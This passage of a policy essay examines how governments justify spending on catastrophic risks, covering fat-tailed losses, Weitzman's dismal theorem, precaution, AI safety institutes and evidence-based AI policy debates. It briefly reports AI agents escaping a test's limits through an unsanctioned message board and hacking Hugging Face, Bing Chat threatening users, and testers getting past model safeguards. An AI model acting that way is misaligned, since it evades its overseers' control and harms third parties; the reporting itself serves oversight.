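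The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Phillips-Robins also quotes, made a related complaint. He said a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for bad estimates is to make better ones. That works for weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, but much less well for events that might happen once in a thousand years, because nobody can score those forecasts.

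Still, writing the number down is useful even if it's a guess, because other people can then dispute it. On this view, officials can spend without evidence from a trial, but they should say how much they assume the spending will reduce the risk and where that figure comes from.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

Another difficulty for officials who accept such numbers is that a few extreme disasters may account for most of the expected loss. Men's heights follow a bell curve, so one very tall man hardly changes the average. Changes in stock prices include more extremes. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American shares, was 50.3%. If the changes had followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the expected maximum would have been around 16%, according to Phillips-Robins. Distributions with this many extremes have fat tails, and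 he lists pandemics, wars and earthquakes as other examples.

The simplest fat-tailed distribution is a power law:

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a} \quad \text{for } x \ge m$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $m$ is the size of the smallest disaster we count, and a lower exponent $a$ means a fatter tail. If $a$ is 1, doubling the size of a disaster halves the chance of exceeding it. Disasters that kill 1 to 2 million people then add as much to the average as those that kill 2 to 4 million, 4 to 8 million, and so on without limit, so the average loss is infinite. It is also infinite if $a$ is below 1. If $a$ is above 1, the average is $am/(a-1)$.

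Actual deaths can't exceed the world's population, but a ceiling doesn't remove the problem. These are the averages for disasters that kill at least 1 million people, with and without a ceiling of 8 billion:

| Exponent | Average deaths, no ceiling | Average deaths, with ceiling | Share of the capped average from disasters that kill over 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 2 million | 0.1% |
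| 1 | Infinite | 10 million | 31% |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 178 million | 83% |

With an exponent of 1, only one in 1,000 of these disasters kills more than a billion people. Perfect records of 100 of them would probably include none that large, and an average taken from those records would leave out nearly a third of the expected loss.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are very hard to escape when we know little about a hazard. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, called the result the dismal theorem. It has four main premises:

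1. Future consumption is uncertain, and nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread.
2. People have to estimate that spread from a limited number of observations, and they can't rule out very large values in advance.
3. An extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing.
4. Nothing guarantees a minimum level of consumption.

Suppose that the growth of consumption follows a bell curve. If we knew its spread, extreme losses would be too unlikely to matter much. Because we don't, we have to average over many bell curves, some of them very wide, and the result has a power-law tail. Weitzman then asks how much consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future:

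$$E[M] = \beta \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

In this formula $y$ is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, $f(y)$ is its probability density, $\beta$ discounts for time, and $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. (If $\eta$ is 2, halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.) As outcomes get worse, $f(y)$ shrinks as a power of $y$ while $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially. The exponential growth outpaces the shrinking probability, so the formula's value is infinite however many observations we have.

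Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should spend everything it has by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on a value of a statistical life extended to the whole of civilisation. If that value is 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. If it is 100 times, which is closer to ordinary estimates for a single life, they should give up 33%. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between these values, so the analysis can't determine how much to spend.

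Weitzman argued from the theorem that the less we know about the worst outcomes, the more they should worry us. He called this a "generalized precautionary principle". It runs against researchers' tendency to disregard a small probability if the evidence for it is weak. He thought the principle mattered less for asteroids, because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. For a poorly understood hazard, it implies that waiting for better evidence before acting can be a serious mistake.

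### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution is important, but thought the theorem applied to far fewer cases because the conditions it requires are limited. He developed this criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

One of Nordhaus's targets was the premise about people with almost nothing. Under Weitzman's assumptions, we should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, and no society behaves like that. This is a good reason not to take the infinity literally. Weitzman answered that any finite limit we impose will then determine the result, as the gap between 33% and 83% shows. He added in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) that Nordhaus's own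 climate models use the same kind of utility function.

Nordhaus also pointed out that a fat tail has to be very fat to produce an infinite expected loss. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and a separate record of disasters in richer countries, and estimated tail exponents from about 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the expected welfare loss is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 4, and Weitzman uses 2 in his own examples. These data are useful, but they describe countries that collapsed while most of the world carried on and could trade with them or send aid. They can't include a collapse of the whole world economy, which is the case in dispute.

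His most useful objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If the worst asteroids are too big for anyone to deflect, they may dominate the expected loss, but they shouldn't affect the choice between two telescopes, because neither would help against them. Weitzman's argument is therefore about evidence of the hazard. A government can accept that a catastrophe would be immeasurably bad and still have no reason to think that a particular programme would make it less likely.

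### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against serious threats before anyone has established their probability. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers such versions sensible, and few people seem to disagree. This version allows a government to act without a trial, but it helps more with doubts about the threat than with doubts about the remedy, because officials can't call a measure cost-effective without some reason to think it works.

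Strong versions of the precautionary principle require much more. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, their statement called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

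In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) objects that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all". Banning nuclear power prevents meltdowns, but it may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. A principle that forbids every step that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both nuclear power and the ban on it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they mind losses more than missed gains and tend to assume that nature is benign.

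This objection is much stronger against some precautions than others. Emptying cities during a nuclear crisis could provoke the attack it is meant to protect people from. The main danger of an unnecessary asteroid telescope is wasted money, so the paradox doesn't stop a government from buying one, though the government still has to consider what else it could do with the money.

In later work Sunstein defended a narrower rule for catastrophic harm. If regulators can describe the worst outcomes but can't put probabilities on them, they may choose the policy whose worst case is least bad (a strategy called maximin), provided that it doesn't cost too much or create a comparable danger. An article in Lawfare applies this rule to AI, arguing that precaution may be justified where a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in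 a World of Uncertainty*, takes the opposite view, arguing that risk-management rules can't prevent harms nobody can foresee and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. That argument is reasonable for harms we can recover from, but less persuasive for a catastrophe that would leave no survivors to learn from it.

Maximin has its own problems. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that under deep uncertainty it would be "equally rational" to choose the policy with the best possible outcome. Phillips-Robins objects on more practical grounds that no policy rules out the worst pandemic, so maximin can't choose between a drug stockpile and a vaccine factory. Officials would have to ask how much each one lowers the risk, which requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) still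 maintains that deep uncertainty is real, but describes the closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

### Rounding small risks down to zero

Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let American agencies go to the other extreme and treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), for instance, the Court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors on the assumption that buried waste would release no radiation, although the commission admitted that this was uncertain. The justices took into account that cautious estimates elsewhere in the same analysis offset the assumption.

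Rounding small probabilities down to zero is sensible for most hazards. No agency can study every remote possibility, and ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of ten deaths will rarely change a decision. But a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all of the roughly 340 million Americans equals 340 expected deaths a year, which rounding down leaves out entirely. A government that rounds down the risk of rare catastrophes does nothing until it has the kind of evidence that only a catastrophe could provide. Weitzman objected to the practice for this reason, and Phillips-Robins would tell agencies not to ignore a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

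### Numbers with written reasons

If governments refuse to round small probabilities down to zero, they risk letting tiny chances of enormous harm dominate every decision. Phillips-Robins discusses an example from the judge Richard Posner, who considered suggestions that a particle accelerator might conceivably destroy the Earth. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of at least $600 million, so anyone who can get such a probability accepted can block an experiment or justify a large programme.

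Part of Phillips-Robins's answer is that bigger claims deserve more suspicion. An estimate that a local clean-up will save ten lives may well be right, but an estimate that it will save billions probably contains a mistake. The other part is the written justification that his amendment to Circular A-4 would require alongside the numbers. He also proposes non-binding principles that would extend this practice to decisions other than formal rules. A separate executive order would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with proposals for reducing them and experts' estimates of their probabilities.

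The proposal requires officials to explain how a measure is supposed to work, but not to test it in a trial. Outsiders can check the explanation. If Britain's health department had published such an explanation for Tamiflu in 2008, it would have had to defend the unpublished analysis behind its estimate of deaths prevented.

Phillips-Robins says less about how good the written reasons have to be, or what should happen when they conflict with the numbers. In the dispute over filters for reactor vents, a requirement to give reasons would have put the disagreement in writing, but the nuclear commissioners would still have had to choose between the calculation and the unquantified benefits their staff cited.

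## What governments said when they funded AI safety institutes

When governments set up AI safety institutes, they published something like the written reasons Phillips-Robins wants for decisions about catastrophic risks, but they included hardly any numbers. Britain moved first and published the most. The founding documents for its institute never claimed that an AI catastrophe was likely, and the first announcement was mostly about economic growth.

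### A taskforce for growth

In April 2023 the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that learn from huge amounts of data and can do many tasks. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* said the money would give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and help businesses and public services adopt AI. It cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple national productivity growth, and a prediction that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade, but it gave no figure for any risk.

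The plan included safety mainly as a way to get people to use AI. Donelan said safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to adopt the technology. The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Vaccine makers could test their products on tens of thousands of people within months, but nobody has a comparable test of whether an AI system is safe.

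Safety became more prominent within weeks. In the UK government's announcement *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak still mentioned growth first, but added that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely.

### Papers for the Bletchley summit

The UK government published its main evidence about the hazard in October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, argued that more research into AI risk was needed. It first described what existing systems could do, such as write working code, help plan laboratory experiments and keep up a lie in simple deception games. It then considered what more capable systems might do, including escape human control, which it called a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

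The discussion paper acknowledged gaps in its evidence. Studies had shown that chatbots could give instructions for obtaining biological and chemical materials, but the paper noted that these studies did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search. The studies therefore could not show how much the chatbots added to what a would-be attacker could already find.

For a second paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), the UK government's science office consulted more than 50 experts. The paper concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. The experts' estimates of when AI might match humans in all areas ranged from 2025 to never.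 The paper also warned that many of those predicting an early date had a commercial interest in doing so.

"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak claim. It was also true of the particle accelerator Posner discussed, and a minister can't use it to decide whether to spend £1 million or £1 billion. The science office's better argument for acting early was that measures against today's AI harms would probably help against some future ones too. That argument holds even if the worst risks turn out not to be real, but it supports only measures that would be useful anyway.

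In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. He said a complete loss of control was possible only in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", and that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. He argued that governments should still take the risk seriously because the consequences would be so serious. This is expected-loss reasoning, though he didn't estimate the probability or the size of the loss.

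### An institute to produce evidence

At the summit in November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that explained the change, gave the institute the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It repeated that some experts feared a catastrophic loss of control, but most of its argument was about what the government didn't know:

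- Companies were testing their own models, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results.
- Some tests, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, required secret knowledge that only governments have.
- Ministers could not regulate AI well until officials understood it better.

Donelan wrote in the foreword that the institute would move the debate away from the "speculative and philosophical" and towards the empirical. So the government was funding the institute partly because the government lacked evidence, an argument that both critics and supporters of AI policy use. On this reasoning, the institute is worth funding if it is likely to find out something that would change a decision, even if nobody can show in advance that it will prevent a disaster.

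The institute is therefore more like an asteroid telescope than DART, because it lowers the risk only if it finds a danger and somebody then acts. Astronomers can rule out an impact once they have tracked an asteroid, but the UK government warned in its policy paper that tests might not reveal everything a model could do. The institute would not declare any system safe, regulate AI or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

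The policy paper promised to keep funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much public money. The institute could meet this condition by showing that AI was becoming more dangerous, without showing that its own work had made anyone safer.

The paper contains no business case, no comparison with other ways of spending the money and no plan for evaluating the institute. British departments normally prepare a business case before spending on this scale and often keep it private, so officials may well have had one. But the public reasons didn't include even a break-even calculation, though a rough one is easy to do. By 2025 the institute's budget was about £66 million a year, and British officials value preventing one death at a little over £2 million. To break even, the institute would have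 to prevent about 30 expected deaths a year. If the disaster would kill a million people in Britain, that means lowering its yearly probability by roughly 1 in 30,000. The published papers offer no way to judge whether testing AI models would achieve this.

### The American institute and its $10 million

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It listed fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security among the dangers of irresponsible use. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order addressed the risk that models might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or might themselves evade human control, but it didn't estimate how likely any of this was.

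The administration then created an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported. NIST suited the argument for the institute, which was that nobody had good ways to measure the safety of advanced AI. In its May 2024 strategy, the institute also made the economic argument that safety would lead to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to innovation.

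Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. The administration asked for nearly $50 million for AI safety work at NIST the following year and did not get the increase. By comparison, Congress approved $300 million for NASA's asteroid telescope for 2026. The institute's problems were evidently its small budget and its reliance on an executive order, rather than a demand from Congress for a trial. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

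### Other countries

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union among the participants in a session on safety testing at Bletchley. Each set up a body of its own the next year. They gave similar reasons but put more weight on trust and industry.

Japan put its institute inside an existing agency for promoting information technology. Singapore gave the job to a university research centre for trustworthy technology, which it had already funded with S$50 million. South Korea presented its institute as a partner to help Korean companies compete abroad, and stressed that it was not a regulator. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that went mostly to computing power.

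Unlike the institutes, the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, which lets it demand information from companies that make general-purpose models and fine those that break the rules. The European Commission did publish a formal impact assessment when it proposed the Act in 2021. But lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the assessment did not cover the part of the law closest to the institutes' work.

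### From safety to security

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would not focus on bias or free speech. He also said that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 policy paper, which listed AI's effect on society, including discrimination and biased outputs, as one of four priorities.

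The institute's mission has also changed. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* page referred to minimising surprise, while the AI Security Institute now aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks" and to develop and test mitigations. Testing mitigations matters for the standard of evidence, because it lets the institute produce evidence on whether they work as well as on the hazards.

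The United States made a sharper change in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for security risks, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American companies. That September it reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well have been accurate, but it also suited a department responsible for promoting American business.

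Governments can defend spending on AI safety institutes more easily by citing security than by citing the risk of losing control of AI, because criminals and hostile states already exist and cyberattacks are frequent enough to measure. But evidence that attackers use AI doesn't show that a government testing centre will stop them.

### Funding and warnings in 2026

The British institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work. Its new vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to a separate AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

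In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) counted this as part of about £415 million for AI security, which also covered cyber defence and £165 million for biosecurity. The Treasury said the institute's share was meant to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. It also argued that the whole security package would give investors confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI, which is much the same argument as in April 2023. One of the new projects is a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the laboratory's backing at up to £300 million, of which up to £200 million is credit for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

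A month later, the institute gave its strongest warning so far in a letter to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that, unless something changes, AI could become more powerful faster than people learn to "oversee and control" it. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this. It also wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. Burnham said he would seek an agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G20 summit in 2027.

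President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, a week after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

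Trump's main reason for the task force was American leadership in a technology he called bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said the task force would protect and improve American lives, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) found no details of its powers, planned actions or oversight. This left little to evaluate under any standard of evidence.

The documents differ in how they justify the spending and in what they claim about the worst case:

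| Document | Main reasons | Claim about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, taskforce announcement, April 2023 | Economic trust, national capability | None |
| UK government, *Frontier AI*, October 2023 | Demonstrated capabilities, expert warning | Hypothetical and disputed |
| UK government, *Future risks*, October 2023 | Expert warning, uncertainty | Cannot be ruled out |
| US executive order, October 2023 | National security, misuse, social harms | Possible, with no estimate |
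| UK government, institute policy paper, November 2023 | Lack of state expertise, national security, economic trust | Some experts are concerned |
| HM Treasury, October 2026 | National security, economic trust | None in its case for the institute |
| Institute's letter to Burnham, November 2026 | Expert warning, recent progress in AI | Loss of control possible, highly uncertain |

Over three years, the government went from calling the hazard "hypothetical" to saying that its own experts believe it could happen on the current course. No document in the table offers comparable evidence that an institute would make the hazard less likely.

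### What the institutes have found

At first the British AI Safety Institute could report only outputs. By early 2024 it had hired 23 technical researchers, wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before their release. Like the number of missile silos destroyed under Nunn-Lugar, these facts show that the programme was active.

The AI Security Institute later measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, recent open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can use this gap to estimate how long they have before a dangerous ability in a closed model becomes available to anyone, including people who will remove the safeguards.

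The institute has run randomized experiments. In a study of political persuasion published in *Science*, its researchers and academic colleagues randomly assigned nearly 77,000 British adults to different conditions, most of them conversations with AI models, and measured how much the participants' opinions changed. Training models to be persuasive made them considerably more persuasive but less accurate. The study shows that trials are possible for some parts of AI risk. It gives strong evidence about a hazard, though a shift in opinion after a conversation is much less serious than a catastrophe.

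There is also some evidence about remedies. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but in one comparison of two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is a good component test. It shows that a safeguard can become much harder to beat, but not whether a determined group would give up after seven hours.

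The clearest case of an institute changing a product came in 2025, when the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. A repaired flaw is a more direct measure of results than the number of staff or tests, although OpenAI's own engineers or another outside tester might have found the same flaws later.

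The British institute acknowledged in its letter to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. That is a good reason to fund research into better techniques, but it also means that ministers can't cite the existing ones as proof that the money is already making AI safer.

### Criticism of the institutes

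Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported early complaints from experts that the government's focus on catastrophic but speculative risks drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The institute's renaming in 2025 didn't settle this criticism, because it shifted the institute towards present dangers such as fraud but away from bias, one of the harms such critics cared about most.

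Others doubt that the institute has enough power, because it depends on companies for access to their models and cannot stop a release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. The institute may lose the access it needs if it criticises companies too harshly, but its findings are worth less if it is too gentle.

An incident in July 2026 made the question more urgent. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, described it in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She wrote that several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Safety engineers learn from near misses like this one, and it was much better evidence of the hazard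 than anything in the 2023 papers. Onwurah asked the government whether companies were testing their models thoroughly enough before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

There is also reason to be cautious about the institute's own warnings, because its funding depends on a continuing need for its work and it is one of the government's main sources of advice on how great that need is. The American civil defence agency was in a similar position in 1978, when it commissioned a study of a programme it would have run. The British institute's researchers may be entirely right about the danger, and they have better access to the models than almost anyone outside the companies. But a government that relies on them for evidence of the danger should get somebody else to judge whether the institute is reducing it.

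## The demand for evidence in AI policy

Governments funded AI safety institutes partly because they lacked evidence about AI, but lawmakers who tried to regulate AI companies were asked to produce evidence first. The best-known case is SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024.

### The veto of SB 1047

The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

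Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and that the bill largely ignored harms with ample evidence, such as discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that nobody had yet developed standard tests that developers could use to check whether a model was capable of critical harm. Her objection about tests is stronger because it holds even if the danger is real.

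California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", but also that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That risk is also hypothetical, and it is a reason to regulate more models. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

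### What the critics ask for

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should add new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He recalled that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape".

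Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, because it compares the world with AI to the world without it. The GPT-2 example is less useful, because it shows that people have raised false alarms about AI but not what a much more capable model could do. Casado's position has changed little since. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode his firm a16z released in January 2026, he and two colleagues argued for regulating harmful uses of AI, but against regulating its development until its marginal risks are better understood. Unless they say how much understanding would be enough, that condition could postpone rules on development indefinitely.

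Seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, took a more moderate position in 2024. They wanted a "high evidentiary standard" only for the risks used to justify "highly committal policy", according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). By July 2025, Bommasani, Narayanan and most of the others had joined new co-authors in asking governments to encourage testing before release, make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal action. They also pointed out that in health policy "evidence" usually means trials or observational data, while economic policymakers accept theory and forecasts as well.

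These critics ask for reliable tests, measured trends and comparisons with older technology, but none of them requires a randomized trial before the government acts. People who use the label "evidence-based" also disagree about what the evidence shows. Lofgren thought there was ample evidence of AI discrimination, but Casper and his co-authors quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, as saying there "hasn't been massive evidence" of it.

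### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor object to one kind of evidence in particular. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

- from past events of the same kind, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction from AI has ever happened
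- from a reliable theory, which together with records of small impacts is how scientists estimate the risk from large asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and politics
- from personal judgement, which varies enormously

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and expert forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more.

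A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who forecasts perfectly except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this flaw affects only about 1% of questions, and worsens the score on each by roughly 0.01 points under a common scoring rule. The average loss is about 0.0001 points a question, which is hard to distinguish from luck. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that a perfect forecaster was better. If both people answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 might be enough, but that is still far more than anyone answers.

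They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They argue this partly on the grounds that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess is not enough. This is a good argument against banning open AI models based on a survey, but a much weaker one against a research grant, which limits people's freedom only through the taxes that fund it.

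They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The same reader asked whether policies should also have to work well if the risk turns out to be high. That is a fair addition to the test, because a policy chosen only for being harmless may do very little in the cases that matter most.

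### Skewed evidence

Casper and colleagues respond to calls for evidence-based AI policy by arguing that the available evidence is skewed, so a government that relies on it will systematically neglect some dangers. Companies choose what to reveal. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Testers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but may miss subtler prejudice in the words it associates with that group.

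Unprecedented harms leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine safe flights, like eighty years without a global catastrophe, are only weak evidence of safety. But engineers had found damage to the rocket seals after earlier flights, and NASA mistakenly discounted this evidence from near misses. Regulators can learn from that mistake and still base their decisions on evidence.

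Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a bias in the other direction, because people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. Both suspicions could be correct, since opinions may overstate the risk of extinction while published measurements may understate harm.

### Tobacco and the question of motive

Industries have often called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as examples, and quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They see a similar danger in AI policy. Seventeen academics published an article on AI policy in 2024 without mentioning that five of them had ties to companies. Those five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms. The group later added a note that some authors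 had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what those affiliations were.

The complaint about disclosure is justified because readers would want to know who might profit from the advice. Casado has been more open about this. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that, as a venture capitalist, he "clearly" had a bias and should not drive the conversation.

But a motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and the comparison with tobacco is limited because the evidence for an AI catastrophe is much thinner. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed. In all the historical examples, the hazard also proved real, so they can't show how often a call for more evidence is a mistake. A fair list would include false alarms, such as the one over GPT-2.

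Companies' interests don't all favour delay either, since a large developer may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. When Bommasani's group restated its case in 2025, it listed many of its members' ties to companies and recommended obligations for AI companies, which a campaign to prevent regulation would be unlikely to do. Casper and his co-authors warn against treating the movement as a single bloc, and they thank Bommasani for discussing their paper with them.

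Most usefully, they distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to require labels immediately, because labels produce information.

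They list 15 such measures for AI, including registering advanced models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine in full and five in part, while Britain had adopted only one, its AI institute. They answer the objection that these rules would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, though this answer is weaker for smaller developers. They also want outside experts, courts and the public to be able to examine developers' documents, because a developer can comply with a documentation rule by producing uninformative paperwork.

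### The evidence dilemma and California's second law

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including Bommasani, Casper, Kapoor and Narayanan, although it does not necessarily represent each contributor's views.

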